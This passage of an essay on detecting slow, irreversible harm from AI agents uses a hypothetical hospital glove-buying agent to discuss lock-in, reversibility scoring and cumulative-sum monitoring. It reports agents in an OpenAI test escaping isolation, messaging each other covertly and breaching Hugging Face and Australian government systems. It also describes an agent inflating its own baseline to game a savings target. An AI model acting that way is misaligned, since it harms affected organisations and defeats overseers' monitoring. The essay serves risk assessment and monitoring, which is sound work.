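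*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for drift. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any "coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. In its view, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces most human work, people lose the income that lets them influence what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

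The two accounts disagree most sharply about whether making each agent's goals safe is enough. If instrumental convergence explains the danger, giving every agent a safe goal removes it. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be sufficient.

Some critics argue that disempowerment would require either misaligned AI systems or a small group of people who kept the benefits for themselves. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask them for warnings, have them invest on their behalf and take back control when necessary. Kulveit and colleagues respond that decision-makers who refuse to hand work to AI lose out to competitors who don't, and that the companies that profit use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That explains why each company might hand over more than everyone would like, but it doesn't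 show that people couldn't agree on a limit. The RealPage settlement, for example, restricted software that many landlords had bought, although it came three years after journalists exposed the practice.

### The missing opposition

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms that would decide how they turn out. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, several things could redirect the process:

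- People act on what they believe AI will do to them, whether or not they are right.
- Those who lose out organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as workers in creative industries have done in strikes over AI.
- Early choices of rules and technology are hard to reverse, and the European Union, China and the United States are making different ones.
- Some people grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others resist systems that seem to restrict their freedom.

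He expects many branching futures, some of them violent. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the mere expectation of very powerful AI, perhaps early enough to prevent such AI from arriving.

The criticism is fair when applied to the stories but overstated when applied to the papers. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and lists as an open problem how to recognise when corrective feedback no longer contains the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss corrective feedback at length because they argue that it will break down.

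Two replies were available before Jedlička wrote. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a 2025 essay, accepts that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states, but argues that all three would come to rely less on people at the same time, so passing the problem from one to another puts more strain on whichever is left. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, proposes a specific mechanism in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they remove it, and challenging the results eventually becomes impossible. Sahoo's account answers the complaint that the scenarios lack a mechanism better than it answers the complaint that they lack opponents.

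Whether resistance changes the outcome depends largely on when it happens. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will disappear. Jedlička is probably right that resistance will change the outcome if it comes while companies and governments still depend on people. If it comes later, history gives little reason to expect success, since he acknowledges that even the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, at a time when the economy still ran on human work. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long period before a revolt interrupts them. His critique therefore makes these scenarios less certain but doesn't show that they are unlikely.

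*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a separate difficulty, that Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on how well institutions serve people now. If institutions already serve people badly, the corrective feedback may be weaker from the start than the argument assumes.

Nobody can rerun the history of civilisation to find out which explanation is right. The hospitals can test explanations by running a simulated glove market as often as they like.

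### Replacing the agent every day

In one version of the simulation, the hospitals run the agent as usual. In another, they replace it every morning with a fresh copy that has the same instruction and the current prices, but no notes and no authority to sign long contracts. The suppliers continue from the previous day in both versions. If supplier concentration still grows at the same rate, the growth did not require the agent's memory or long contracts, and the setting explains it.

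Krueger and colleagues tried a similar method, which they call context swapping. They trained several learners at once and kept moving each one to a different copy of its environment, so that a learner that invested in one copy left before it could benefit. In two very simple tests, this nearly eliminated investing, although investing still made up as much as 20% of behaviour in some runs with few learners. Swapping didn't work well in the news service, where every article raises interest in its topic, whichever learner recommends it. An assessor should expect fresh copies to work poorly too wherever the effect comes mostly from the setting.

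A fresh copy of the system could also arrive at the same plan every morning. A simple test by Krueger and colleagues shows how hard it is to rule out far-sighted behaviour. A learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more immediately, while cooperating earns a full point more on the next turn. The researchers set the learners to count only the immediate reward, so they should always have defected. With Q-learning, a common training method, three of five runs settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

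The hospitals should therefore tell each fresh copy of the agent that only today's costs count. They should also run a version without any AI, in which a short program buys the cheapest acceptable gloves every day. If the program concentrates the market as quickly as the agent does, the hospitals can explain the result without assuming the agent had a plan.

### Deploying it in one hospital

The other test is to let the agent buy for one hospital while people buy for the other 19. If the harm disappears, scale explains it.

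When the agent buys for all 20 hospitals, the cheapest maker's share of the region's glove market rises from 25% to 55%, and the other three makers close. When it buys for only one hospital, the shift in orders is a twentieth as large. The cheapest maker's share rises to 26.5%, and the other three all survive because each keeps sales of $2.45 million, above the $2 million it needs to stay open.

This result alone doesn't exclude a power-seeking agent, because scale also provides leverage. One hospital accounts for only 2% of a maker's sales, so an agent that wanted a dependent supplier would have no reason to try. The hospitals need both tests:

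| Fresh copies in 20 hospitals | Usual agent in one hospital | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm continues | Harm vanishes | Many cheap orders add up, with or without a plan |
| Harm vanishes | Harm vanishes | Notes or contracts do damage only at scale, and a plan to gain leverage is possible |
| Harm vanishes | Harm continues | Something the agent remembers or signs does damage by itself, such as a long contract that ties up a small supplier |
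| Harm continues | Harm continues | The cause may lie outside the agent, so run the market without it |

They could also give each hospital its own agent and prevent the 20 agents from sharing information. If the makers still close, 20 separate agents following the same rule are enough to cause the harm without central control.

### Reading mixed results

Results will often fall between these rows. Suppose the cheapest maker's share of the hospitals' glove orders rises from 25% to 85% with the usual agent, but only to 61% with fresh copies. The fresh copies reproduce 36 points of the 60-point rise, so the setting seems to explain 60% of the growth in concentration.

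The setting explains most of the concentration, but without the notes and contracts it explains none of the closures. With the usual agent, each of the other three makers sells $200,000 of gloves to the hospitals and $1.5 million to clinics and care homes, a total of $1.7 million, so all three close. With fresh copies, each sells $520,000 to the hospitals and $2.02 million in total, so all three survive.

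Limiting the agent to one hospital would also prevent every closure. Each factor therefore seems to explain 100% of the harm, for a total of 200%. The hospitals should record that the closures require both factors, so removing either one would prevent them. They shouldn't try to divide the closures between the two factors.

The fresh-copy test removes the agent's notes and long contracts together, so the next step is to restore them one at a time. If the closures return with the contracts alone, foresight isn't needed to explain them, because a two-year contract keeps orders away from a rival even after the rival cuts its price. If they return with the notes alone, the hospitals should read the notes for signs of a plan, such as a remark about making a supplier dependent. A ranking of suppliers by price would suggest a habit instead. The hospitals can then repeat the deadline test, this time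 checking whether the agent still concentrates its orders when there is no time left to benefit.

A small difference between the two sets of runs could easily be due to chance. If makers close in 15 of 25 runs with the usual agent and in 9 of 25 with fresh copies, the hospitals should run more simulations before they choose a remedy.

The simulated suppliers also behave only as their designers decided. If the designers assume that a maker with falling sales never cuts its prices or finds new customers, every version of the agent will look more dangerous than it is, and the hospitals will blame the setting too much. The hospitals should repeat the tests with makers that can do both. If the closures then occur only with the usual agent, its notes and contracts matter more than the original simulation suggested.

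## Grading harm by whether it can be undone

Once the hospitals know what harms their agent is causing, they have to decide which to deal with first. Scoring each harm by the size of the damage works well enough for a wrong delivery, but it gives the wrong score when the agent changes the market it buys from.

### Why size isn't enough

Suppose a wrong pack size in the agent's notes costs the hospitals $20,000 a month, and an awkward catalogue format that the agent asked suppliers to use costs $5,000 a month in extra work. The pack-size error does four times as much harm each month, but a buyer who spots it can correct the notes in a minute. Changing the format would mean persuading dozens of suppliers to redo their catalogues.

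Let *q* be the chance that someone repairs a harm in any given month. If *q* stays constant, the chance that the harm outlasts *n* months is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and its average duration in months is

1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1/*q*

That is two months at *q* = 0.5 and a hundred months at *q* = 0.01. If *q* is 0.5 for the pack size and 0.01 for the format, the pack size will cost $40,000 in total and the format $500,000.

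Environment shaping can also lower *q* for harms that haven't happened yet. With four glove makers in the region, the hospitals might have a 50% chance each month of finding a replacement for faulty gloves. With one maker left, the chance might be 10%, and a fault that costs $20,000 a month would cost $200,000 on average instead of $40,000. When the agent moves the orders, nobody has received a faulty glove yet, so a score based on size records no harm.

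### A closed supplier and a shared format

A harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, which makes *q* zero. The grade therefore depends on how the assessor describes that state. When one of four competing glove makers closes, its staff take other jobs and its owner sells the machines. The loss is irreversible if the assessor describes the earlier state as buying gloves from that particular firm, but a new firm could reverse it if the description is having four firms compete for orders.

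The catalogue format is a case of lock-in because the hospitals can still abandon it, but doing so costs more as more suppliers use it. If converting one supplier's catalogue costs $4,000, abandoning the format costs $20,000 when five suppliers use it and $240,000 when 60 do.

The formula 1/*q* for the average number of months before the hospitals leave is too optimistic about lock-in, because *q*, the monthly chance of leaving, falls as the cost of leaving rises. If *q* stayed at 10%, the hospitals would leave after ten months on average. If *q* starts at 10% and drops by a fifth every month, there is a 60% probability that they never leave, even though leaving doesn't become impossible in any single month.

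### How lock-in starts

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) traces lock-in to increasing returns, which occur when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Its model has two technologies and two kinds of adopter, who arrive in random order. Each kind naturally prefers a different technology.

In the hospital example, suppose each supplier prefers one of two formats by 5 points, and every existing user adds 1 point to a format's value. While the formats have similar numbers of users, suppliers follow their own preferences. Once one format leads by six users, even suppliers who prefer the other will choose it, and the lead only grows. If both kinds of supplier are equally common, this happens after an average of 36 suppliers have chosen. Which format wins depends on chance, and Arthur showed that the winner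 can be the format that would have served everyone worse in the long run.

A purchasing agent can settle the contest between formats without any element of chance by asking the first six suppliers to use the same one. It could do this simply by habitually reusing one template. To reopen the contest later, the hospitals would have to pay three suppliers to switch if the format leads by 10, or 28 if it leads by 60.

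### Can beliefs lock in too?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots could lock in what people believe. Language models learn opinions from their users, repeat those opinions to users, and then learn from those users again.

In one mathematical model, users take noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and tell an AI adviser what they believe. The adviser combines their beliefs and reports back. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes that user's own earlier belief, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

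Let *N* be the number of users plus the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the adviser's. One trip around the loop multiplies existing confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this value is above 1, confidence in early errors grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of something false. At 1 or below, the group converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. In 15 numerical simulations at each of several values, every run at 1.1 settled on a false answer. The researchers caution that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, so large groups don't automatically cross the threshold. The model also leaves out influences such as fact-checking.

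The researchers then had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an "authority", which read everyone's views and sent back a summary. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one extreme. I don't think we can learn much about people from this, because the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

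The researchers analysed about 838,000 real-world chatbot conversations from 167,062 users over a year and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users also pointed to a decline on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

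Qiu and colleagues call this evidence early-stage, and another change on the same dates could explain it. Less varied messages also don't show that people hold false beliefs or would find it hard to change their minds. The researchers define lock-in as irreversible, which a year of conversations can't establish. Their most useful idea for an assessor is that variety falls before lock-in is complete. So the hospitals could count the formats in use and the firms that bid while leaving is still cheap.

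### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has a value of its own when an action can't be undone and better information is expected. This holds even for people who are indifferent to risk.

Suppose an exclusive contract with one glove maker would save the hospitals $10,000, but there is a 30% chance that it would drive the other makers out of business and cost $30,000. Signing now is worth

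$10,000 − 0.3 × $30,000 = $1,000

If the hospitals wait three months, the saving shrinks by $2,000, but they find out whether the other makers would survive. They then sign only if it is safe, so waiting is worth

0.7 × ($10,000 − $2,000) = $5,600

A reviewer who did only the first calculation would approve the contract, because the expected result is positive.

For a gain *G*, a loss *L*, a probability of danger *p* and a cost of delay *c*, waiting is better when

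*p*(*L* − *G*) > (1 − *p*)*c*

In this example, that means whenever the chance of danger is above about 9%. But if the hospitals could cancel the contract in time to limit the loss to $12,000, signing now would be worth $6,400 and they would have no reason to wait.

They also have to learn something from waiting. If they learned nothing in the three months, they would face the same gamble for a smaller saving, and signing would be worth −$1,000. This is a serious problem when harm is slow. In the earlier example, the glove makers took 18 months to close, so the hospitals might learn very little from watching their sales for three months. They would probably learn more by asking the glove makers how much they depend on the hospitals' orders. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm if patients go without supplies.

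### Measuring the options an agent removes

Some researchers have tried to give agents a reason to keep options open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, proposed a penalty based on how much harder an action makes it to reach other states, compared with doing nothing:

Penalty = average over all states of max(reachability after doing nothing − reachability after the action, 0)

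A state *n* steps away has a reachability of γⁿ, where γ is again a discount factor, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. Suppose γ is 0.9 per month and the hospitals could now return to having two competing glove makers within two months, so that state scores 0.81. If a contract lengthens the return to ten months, the score drops to 0.35, and the state adds 0.46 to the sum that the formula averages. If the contract makes the return impossible, the state adds the full 0.81. The measure therefore counts lock-in as harmful, but less serious than irreversible harm.

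*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) bases its penalty on goals instead of states. The penalty grows with any change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. If a contract raises the agent's ability to get low prices from one maker by 2 (from 10 to 12) and cuts its ability to switch makers by 5 (from 8 to 3), the changes add up to 7. Penalising gains makes sense for an agent that might gather leverage over a supplier, but it would also discourage the agent from collecting price data, which the hospitals want it to do.

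The original experiments for both measures used small grid worlds, where a computer can work out which states the agent could still reach, but nobody can list every state of a glove market. Both also measure only what the agent can reach, so an agent that can import gloves may keep its own options while the region's clinics lose theirs. The hospitals could use a rougher version by choosing half a dozen options that they or the clinics want to keep, then estimating how long each would take to use before and after an action.

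### Rewinding an agent's own work

A more direct approach is to save earlier states and go back to them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves an agent's context and files every time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, writes itself a short note about what went wrong, and resumes from that checkpoint.

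On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with rewinding and 62.2% without it. When the researchers rewound the agent's context but not its files, success dropped to 43.9%, which is worse than with no rewinding. The agent no longer had a record of what it had done, but it still had to work with the files it had changed.

In one task, GPT-5.4 mini ran a tool in the wrong mode and overwrote six deliberately damaged image files with valid ones. Without rewinding, it later made new damaged files that caused the right errors, but it failed the task because their contents didn't match the originals. With rewinding, it recovered the originals and finished. Like the remade files, a new glove maker would be a substitute that is good enough for some purposes and not for others.

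AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the hospital agent deletes a price list, rewinding can restore it, but if the agent emails an order, the supplier still has the order after the rewind. The agent might order twice if it rewinds to a point before the email and its note doesn't mention the email. Rewinding therefore works well against errors that accumulate in files, but it can do almost nothing about a supplier's closure.

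### How rules and company frameworks use the idea

Before the European Commission adds a use of AI to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider, among other things, how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. The Commission may not count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. That is a sensible precaution for lawmakers, but an assessor of a single agent needs finer distinctions, because under this rule a rash that clears up in a week gets the same grade for reversibility as a death.

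The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers several features to consider when they select systemic risks. According to Chin, these include high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, and being difficult or impossible to reverse. Because the features are separate, a slow harm can still score highly for being hard to reverse. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also allows for slow harm by including damage to societal trust among the factors that can make an impact severe or catastrophic.

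OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter. It defines severe harm purely by size, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To join the categories the company tracks most closely, a risk must also meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible remedy exists.

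| | A feasible remedy exists | No feasible remedy exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People feel the harm immediately** | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
| **People feel the harm later** | Fails the criterion | Meets the criterion |

The criterion leaves out slow harm only while people could still remedy it, but lock-in is harm of this kind in its early stages. A far larger version of the hospitals' format problem would not meet the criterion while leaving the format was easy, and would meet it only once leaving was no longer feasible. A remedy can also be feasible but unlikely to happen. If anyone could carry it out, but the chance that someone does is 1% each month, the harm lasts a hundred months on average.

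Grading harm by whether it can be undone may have affected a real decision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found no technical explanation for dropping persuasion other than this criterion, which he traces to Meta. He objects that a developer has to track risks long before they become problems. The criterion has some merit, since a company can't track everything and society has time to respond to slow harm. Even thezvi thinks it is partly unfair to call the criterion "engineered rather than principled".

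The framework also treats long horizons narrowly. It puts "long-range autonomy" in a lower tier, for further research, and defines it as the ability to carry out a threat, such as a cyberattack, through a long sequence of actions. An agent that spent a year making a market more concentrated wouldn't meet that definition.

In 2026, before it began rewriting this framework, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies alongside it and was written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The new document includes harmful manipulation as a risk category, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory. Its definition of systemic risk covers, among other things, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the older framework's, but the single-incident condition is poorly suited to slow harm. With RealPage's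 rent-setting software, for example, any overcharge built up month by month across many apartments, so it is hard to say what the incident would be.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and security. For example, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity, which suits a break-in much better than the slow decline of a supplier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework to rate its Astra model on 1 September. Anyone who cites the 2025 criterion should check whether a later version keeps it.

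### A score for the hospital agent

The hospitals need a score that handles both permanent and temporary harm. Since 1/*q* is infinite when *q* is zero, they should choose a fixed period of *H* months. The average duration within that period is

(1 − (1 − *q*)ᴴ)/*q*

or simply *H* if *q* is zero. Over ten years, three harms might compare like this:

| Harm | Damage per month | Monthly chance of repair | Average duration | Expected damage |
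| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong pack size in the notes | $20,000 | 0.5 | 2 months | $40,000 |
| Awkward catalogue format | $5,000 | 0.01 | 70 months | $350,000 |
| Closure of the only maker of an unusual glove size | $3,000 | 0 | 120 months | $360,000 |

The order is the reverse of a ranking by monthly damage. To fill in such a table, an assessor could work through these steps:

1. Describe the earlier state that matters, and say who is worse off without it.
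2. Estimate the damage per month, including damage to outsiders and any growth in it.
3. Ask the people who would have to make the repair how long similar repairs have taken, and turn their answers into a range for *q*.
4. Estimate *q* again for a year from now. If it is falling, set a date by which to decide whether to leave.
5. Calculate the expected damage at both ends of the range.
6. List any other repairs that the action would slow down, such as replacing a faulty batch.
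7. If *q* is falling or close to zero, compare acting now with waiting. These are also the cases where limits on the agent's authority matter most.

Deaths and serious injuries belong in a separate column, because giving them a monthly dollar figure would imply that enough savings on gloves could make up for them.

Small values of *q* are hard to estimate. If the hospitals have used a format for 60 months and never managed to leave it, the true monthly chance of leaving could plausibly be anything from zero to about 5%, so the average duration could be anywhere from about 20 months to forever. The hospitals should report that range rather than a single number.

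Compensating for a harm is different from undoing it, though the two are easy to confuse. A payment to the glove maker's owner may be fair, but it doesn't reopen the factory or lower the clinics' prices.

The hospitals also shouldn't reject everything that can't be undone, because irreversibility makes a harm worse but doesn't make a harmless action harmful. A used surgical glove can't be returned, for example, and curing a patient is a permanent change.

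Finally, the hospitals have to score the whole pattern of orders, because any single order is easy to move back to its old supplier and would get a high *q*. For the pattern, *q* is the chance that somebody restores enough orders before the maker closes.

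## Detecting harm that appears late

To move orders back before a glove maker closes, the hospitals must notice in time that it is in trouble. Latency is the delay between an action and its first visible effect. For the glove makers' closures, it was 18 months.

Long trials before release catch some harm that appears late, but the agent keeps buying after the trial ends, so the hospitals have to monitor it for as long as it runs. They also have to keep monitoring for a while after it stops, because the effects of its last orders may not have appeared yet.

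### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a vendor reports that its agents have run for 1,000 agent-months (one agent running for one month, a thousand times over) without a serious incident. If every agent-month has the same chance *p* of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record over *n* agent-months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

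(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If no incidents occur in n agent-months, the monthly rate per agent is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 agent-months without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% a month, or about 36 incidents a year among 1,000 agents.

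The limit applies only to harm that had time to appear. If a harm takes 18 months to show, an agent that has run for 20 months provides only two months of useful evidence, and one that has run for ten months provides none. The same 1,000 agent-months can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| How the vendor got 1,000 agent-months | Months that could reveal an 18-month harm | Highest plausible monthly rate of that harm |
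| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 agents for 1 month | 0 | No limit |
| 100 agents for 10 months | 0 | No limit |
| 50 agents for 20 months | 100 | 3% |
| 20 agents for 50 months | 640 | 0.5% |

The hospitals should ask the vendor how long its oldest agents have run, as well as for the total.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. If the vendor detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%. The rule also requires the agent-months to be independent, and they aren't when many agents buy in the same market. For damage to the region's glove market, 20 agents running for a year provide 12 months of evidence, not 240. Twelve months without an incident are compatible with a rate as high as 22% a month.

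### A chart that adds up small increases

Once the agent is running, the hospitals need to notice when something gets slightly worse and stays that way. Suppose nurses normally report ten shortages a week, meaning that an item they need is not in stock. If the average rises to 12, no single week will look unusual, because weeks with 12 or 13 were already common.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess from week to week. The hospitals would set it up as follows:

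1. Choose a baseline, here ten shortages a week.
2. Choose an allowance, the excess they are willing to ignore. Here it is one.
3. Each week, subtract the baseline and the allowance from the number of shortages, and add the result to a running sum.
4. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a good month can't hide a later problem.
5. Raise the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 15.

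If *x* is this week's number of shortages, the new sum is max(0, old sum + *x* − 11). Five weeks might look like this:

| Week | Shortages | Shortages minus 11 | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | +4 | 6 |

When the average is 12, the sum grows by about one a week, so it should take roughly 15 weeks to reach the threshold. A formula by another statistician, David Siegmund, gives a better estimate and also shows how often the alarm will go off for no reason:

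Average weeks until an alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average weekly change in the sum, ignoring resets, divided by the standard deviation of the weekly count. *b* is 1.166 plus the threshold divided by the same standard deviation. If shortages occur independently, the standard deviation is about √10, or 3.16, so *b* is 5.91.

If shortages rise to 12 a week, the average change is +1 and Δ is 0.316, which gives 14 weeks until an alarm. If they stay at ten, the average change is −1 and Δ is −0.316, which gives 186 weeks, so the hospitals would get about one false alarm every three and a half years.

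Checking each week separately works much less well. An alarm that went off whenever a week had 19 or more shortages would take 27 weeks on average to detect the same rise and would still give a false alarm every 2.7 years.

The hospitals can choose a different threshold if they would rather have a faster alarm or fewer false ones:

| Threshold | Average time to detect a rise from 10 to 12 | Average time between false alarms |
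| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 weeks | 1.1 years |
| 15 | 14 weeks | 3.6 years |
| 20 | 19 weeks | 10 years |

False alarms become more frequent as the number of charts grows. If the hospitals kept 20 independent charts with a threshold of 15, the charts together would give a false alarm about every nine weeks. Staff might start to ignore them all, so a few well-chosen charts are better. Winter illness could also cause a false alarm every January, so the baseline should be the expected number of shortages for that time of year.

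When an alarm goes off, staff can use the chart to estimate when the rise began. The week after the sum was last at zero is a reasonable estimate, and they can start reading the agent's records from that week.

Shortages are a late sign of trouble in the glove market, because they may not increase until makers have closed, when the damage is already hard to undo. The hospitals should also chart something that changes earlier, such as each maker's share of their orders, which would move in the first month. Early changes often turn out to be harmless, so an alarm on order shares justifies calling the makers but not shutting down the agent.

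### Baselines that move with the agent

An agent that runs for years can change the baseline that people judge it against, even without intending to. Suppose shortages rise by 0.1 a week, from ten to about 15 over a year, and the hospitals update their baseline every week to the average of the previous 12 weeks. The baseline would then stay only 0.65 behind the current figure. That is less than the allowance of one, so only random variation would set off the alarm. With a fixed baseline of ten, the alarm would go off after about half a year.

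The agent can also change what people record. If it automatically sends a substitute whenever the right glove is out of stock, nurses may stop reporting shortages even though they still don't have the gloves they need. The agent can also shift a market benchmark. The hospitals buy $4 million of the region's $10 million of gloves, so if the agent's orders raise prices for everyone, the prices it pays will compare just as well with the regional average as before.

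Planning ahead gives an agent a reason to do this deliberately. Suppose the hospitals use spending in the agent's first year as the baseline for its savings in the second and third. Every extra dollar it spends in the first year adds one dollar to its apparent savings in each of the next two years. An agent that aims only to reduce this year's costs has no reason to inflate the baseline, but one with a three-year savings target does. The hospitals should therefore take the baseline from a period before the agent started and store it where the agent can't change it.

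A fixed baseline becomes outdated because prices, patients and suppliers change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A comparison group solves much of this problem. Suppose that after a factory fire, weekly shortages rise from 10 to 15 at hospitals where the agent does the buying, and from 10 to 13 at similar hospitals where people do it. The fire probably explains three of the five extra shortages at the agent's hospitals, which leaves two to investigate.

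The comparison group has to be one that the agent's actions don't affect. Hospitals in another region with other suppliers would work, but clinics in the same region would not, because they buy gloves from the same makers as the agent.

Comparing groups also delays detection, because the other group's count varies from week to week too. If the hospitals chart the difference between two groups that each average ten shortages a week, they have to raise the threshold from 15 to about 26 to keep false alarms equally rare. Detecting a rise of two shortages a week then takes about 22 weeks instead of 14. Averaging several comparison groups would shorten the delay somewhat.

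### OpenAI's search through its own records

The largest known search for unnoticed agent activity began after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents exchanging messages there and reaching the internet without permission. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, but the leaders who handled it didn't know how significant the messages were. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI investigated only after a security alert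 on 19 July, and connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

The alert came 68 days after the first note, about seven weeks after one team had seen the problem, and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The information was already inside the company but hadn't reached the people who needed it, so more data would not have fixed this.

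A cumulative-sum chart might have helped, because it is designed to pick up gradual increases. When OpenAI later examined a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, it found that both serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task had become more common as training went on. But OpenAI had first used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of such behaviour, so a chart kept in May or June would have missed many of the events that the later search counted.

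The investigation found other cases, including some on Australian government websites. The agents had been looking for answers to research questions, such as how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions.

| Where the agents went | When | When OpenAI found out | When it told those affected | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | From about 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | About 1.5 weeks |
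| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Fire history service in New South Wales | June | 29 September | 1 October | 13 to 17 weeks |

The date of the Medicare incident comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports when officials learned of both Australian cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), the Guardian reported that OpenAI discovered the New South Wales case on 29 September and told the government after a 48-hour review.

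In the Medicare case, about four of the 12 weeks passed after OpenAI had found the activity, so better detection wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, that the notice then went to a general government inbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for how it had handled its response. The hospitals can avoid the same problem by deciding before launch who will contact suppliers and clinics, and how soon.

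By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its own AI agents. It is searching about 50 petabytes of records, according to a company update quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI estimates that a person would need 66 million years to read that much plain text. It is working backwards month by month, using about 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

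A broad search picks out possible cases, three rounds of AI review narrow them down, and human investigators examine what is left. This is probably the only practical approach at such a scale, but each stage can discard real cases. If each of the four automated stages kept 90% of the real cases that reached it, the investigators would see only about 66% of them. An assessor could estimate the actual loss by hiding known cases in the records and counting how many reach the investigators.

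The number of notices is easy to misread. OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model has got around the organisation's security controls without permission or disrupted its services, and it leans towards sending a notice when unsure. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the figure comes from a broad review that was still under way. A notice doesn't prove that anyone's private data leaked. After a month of searching, OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

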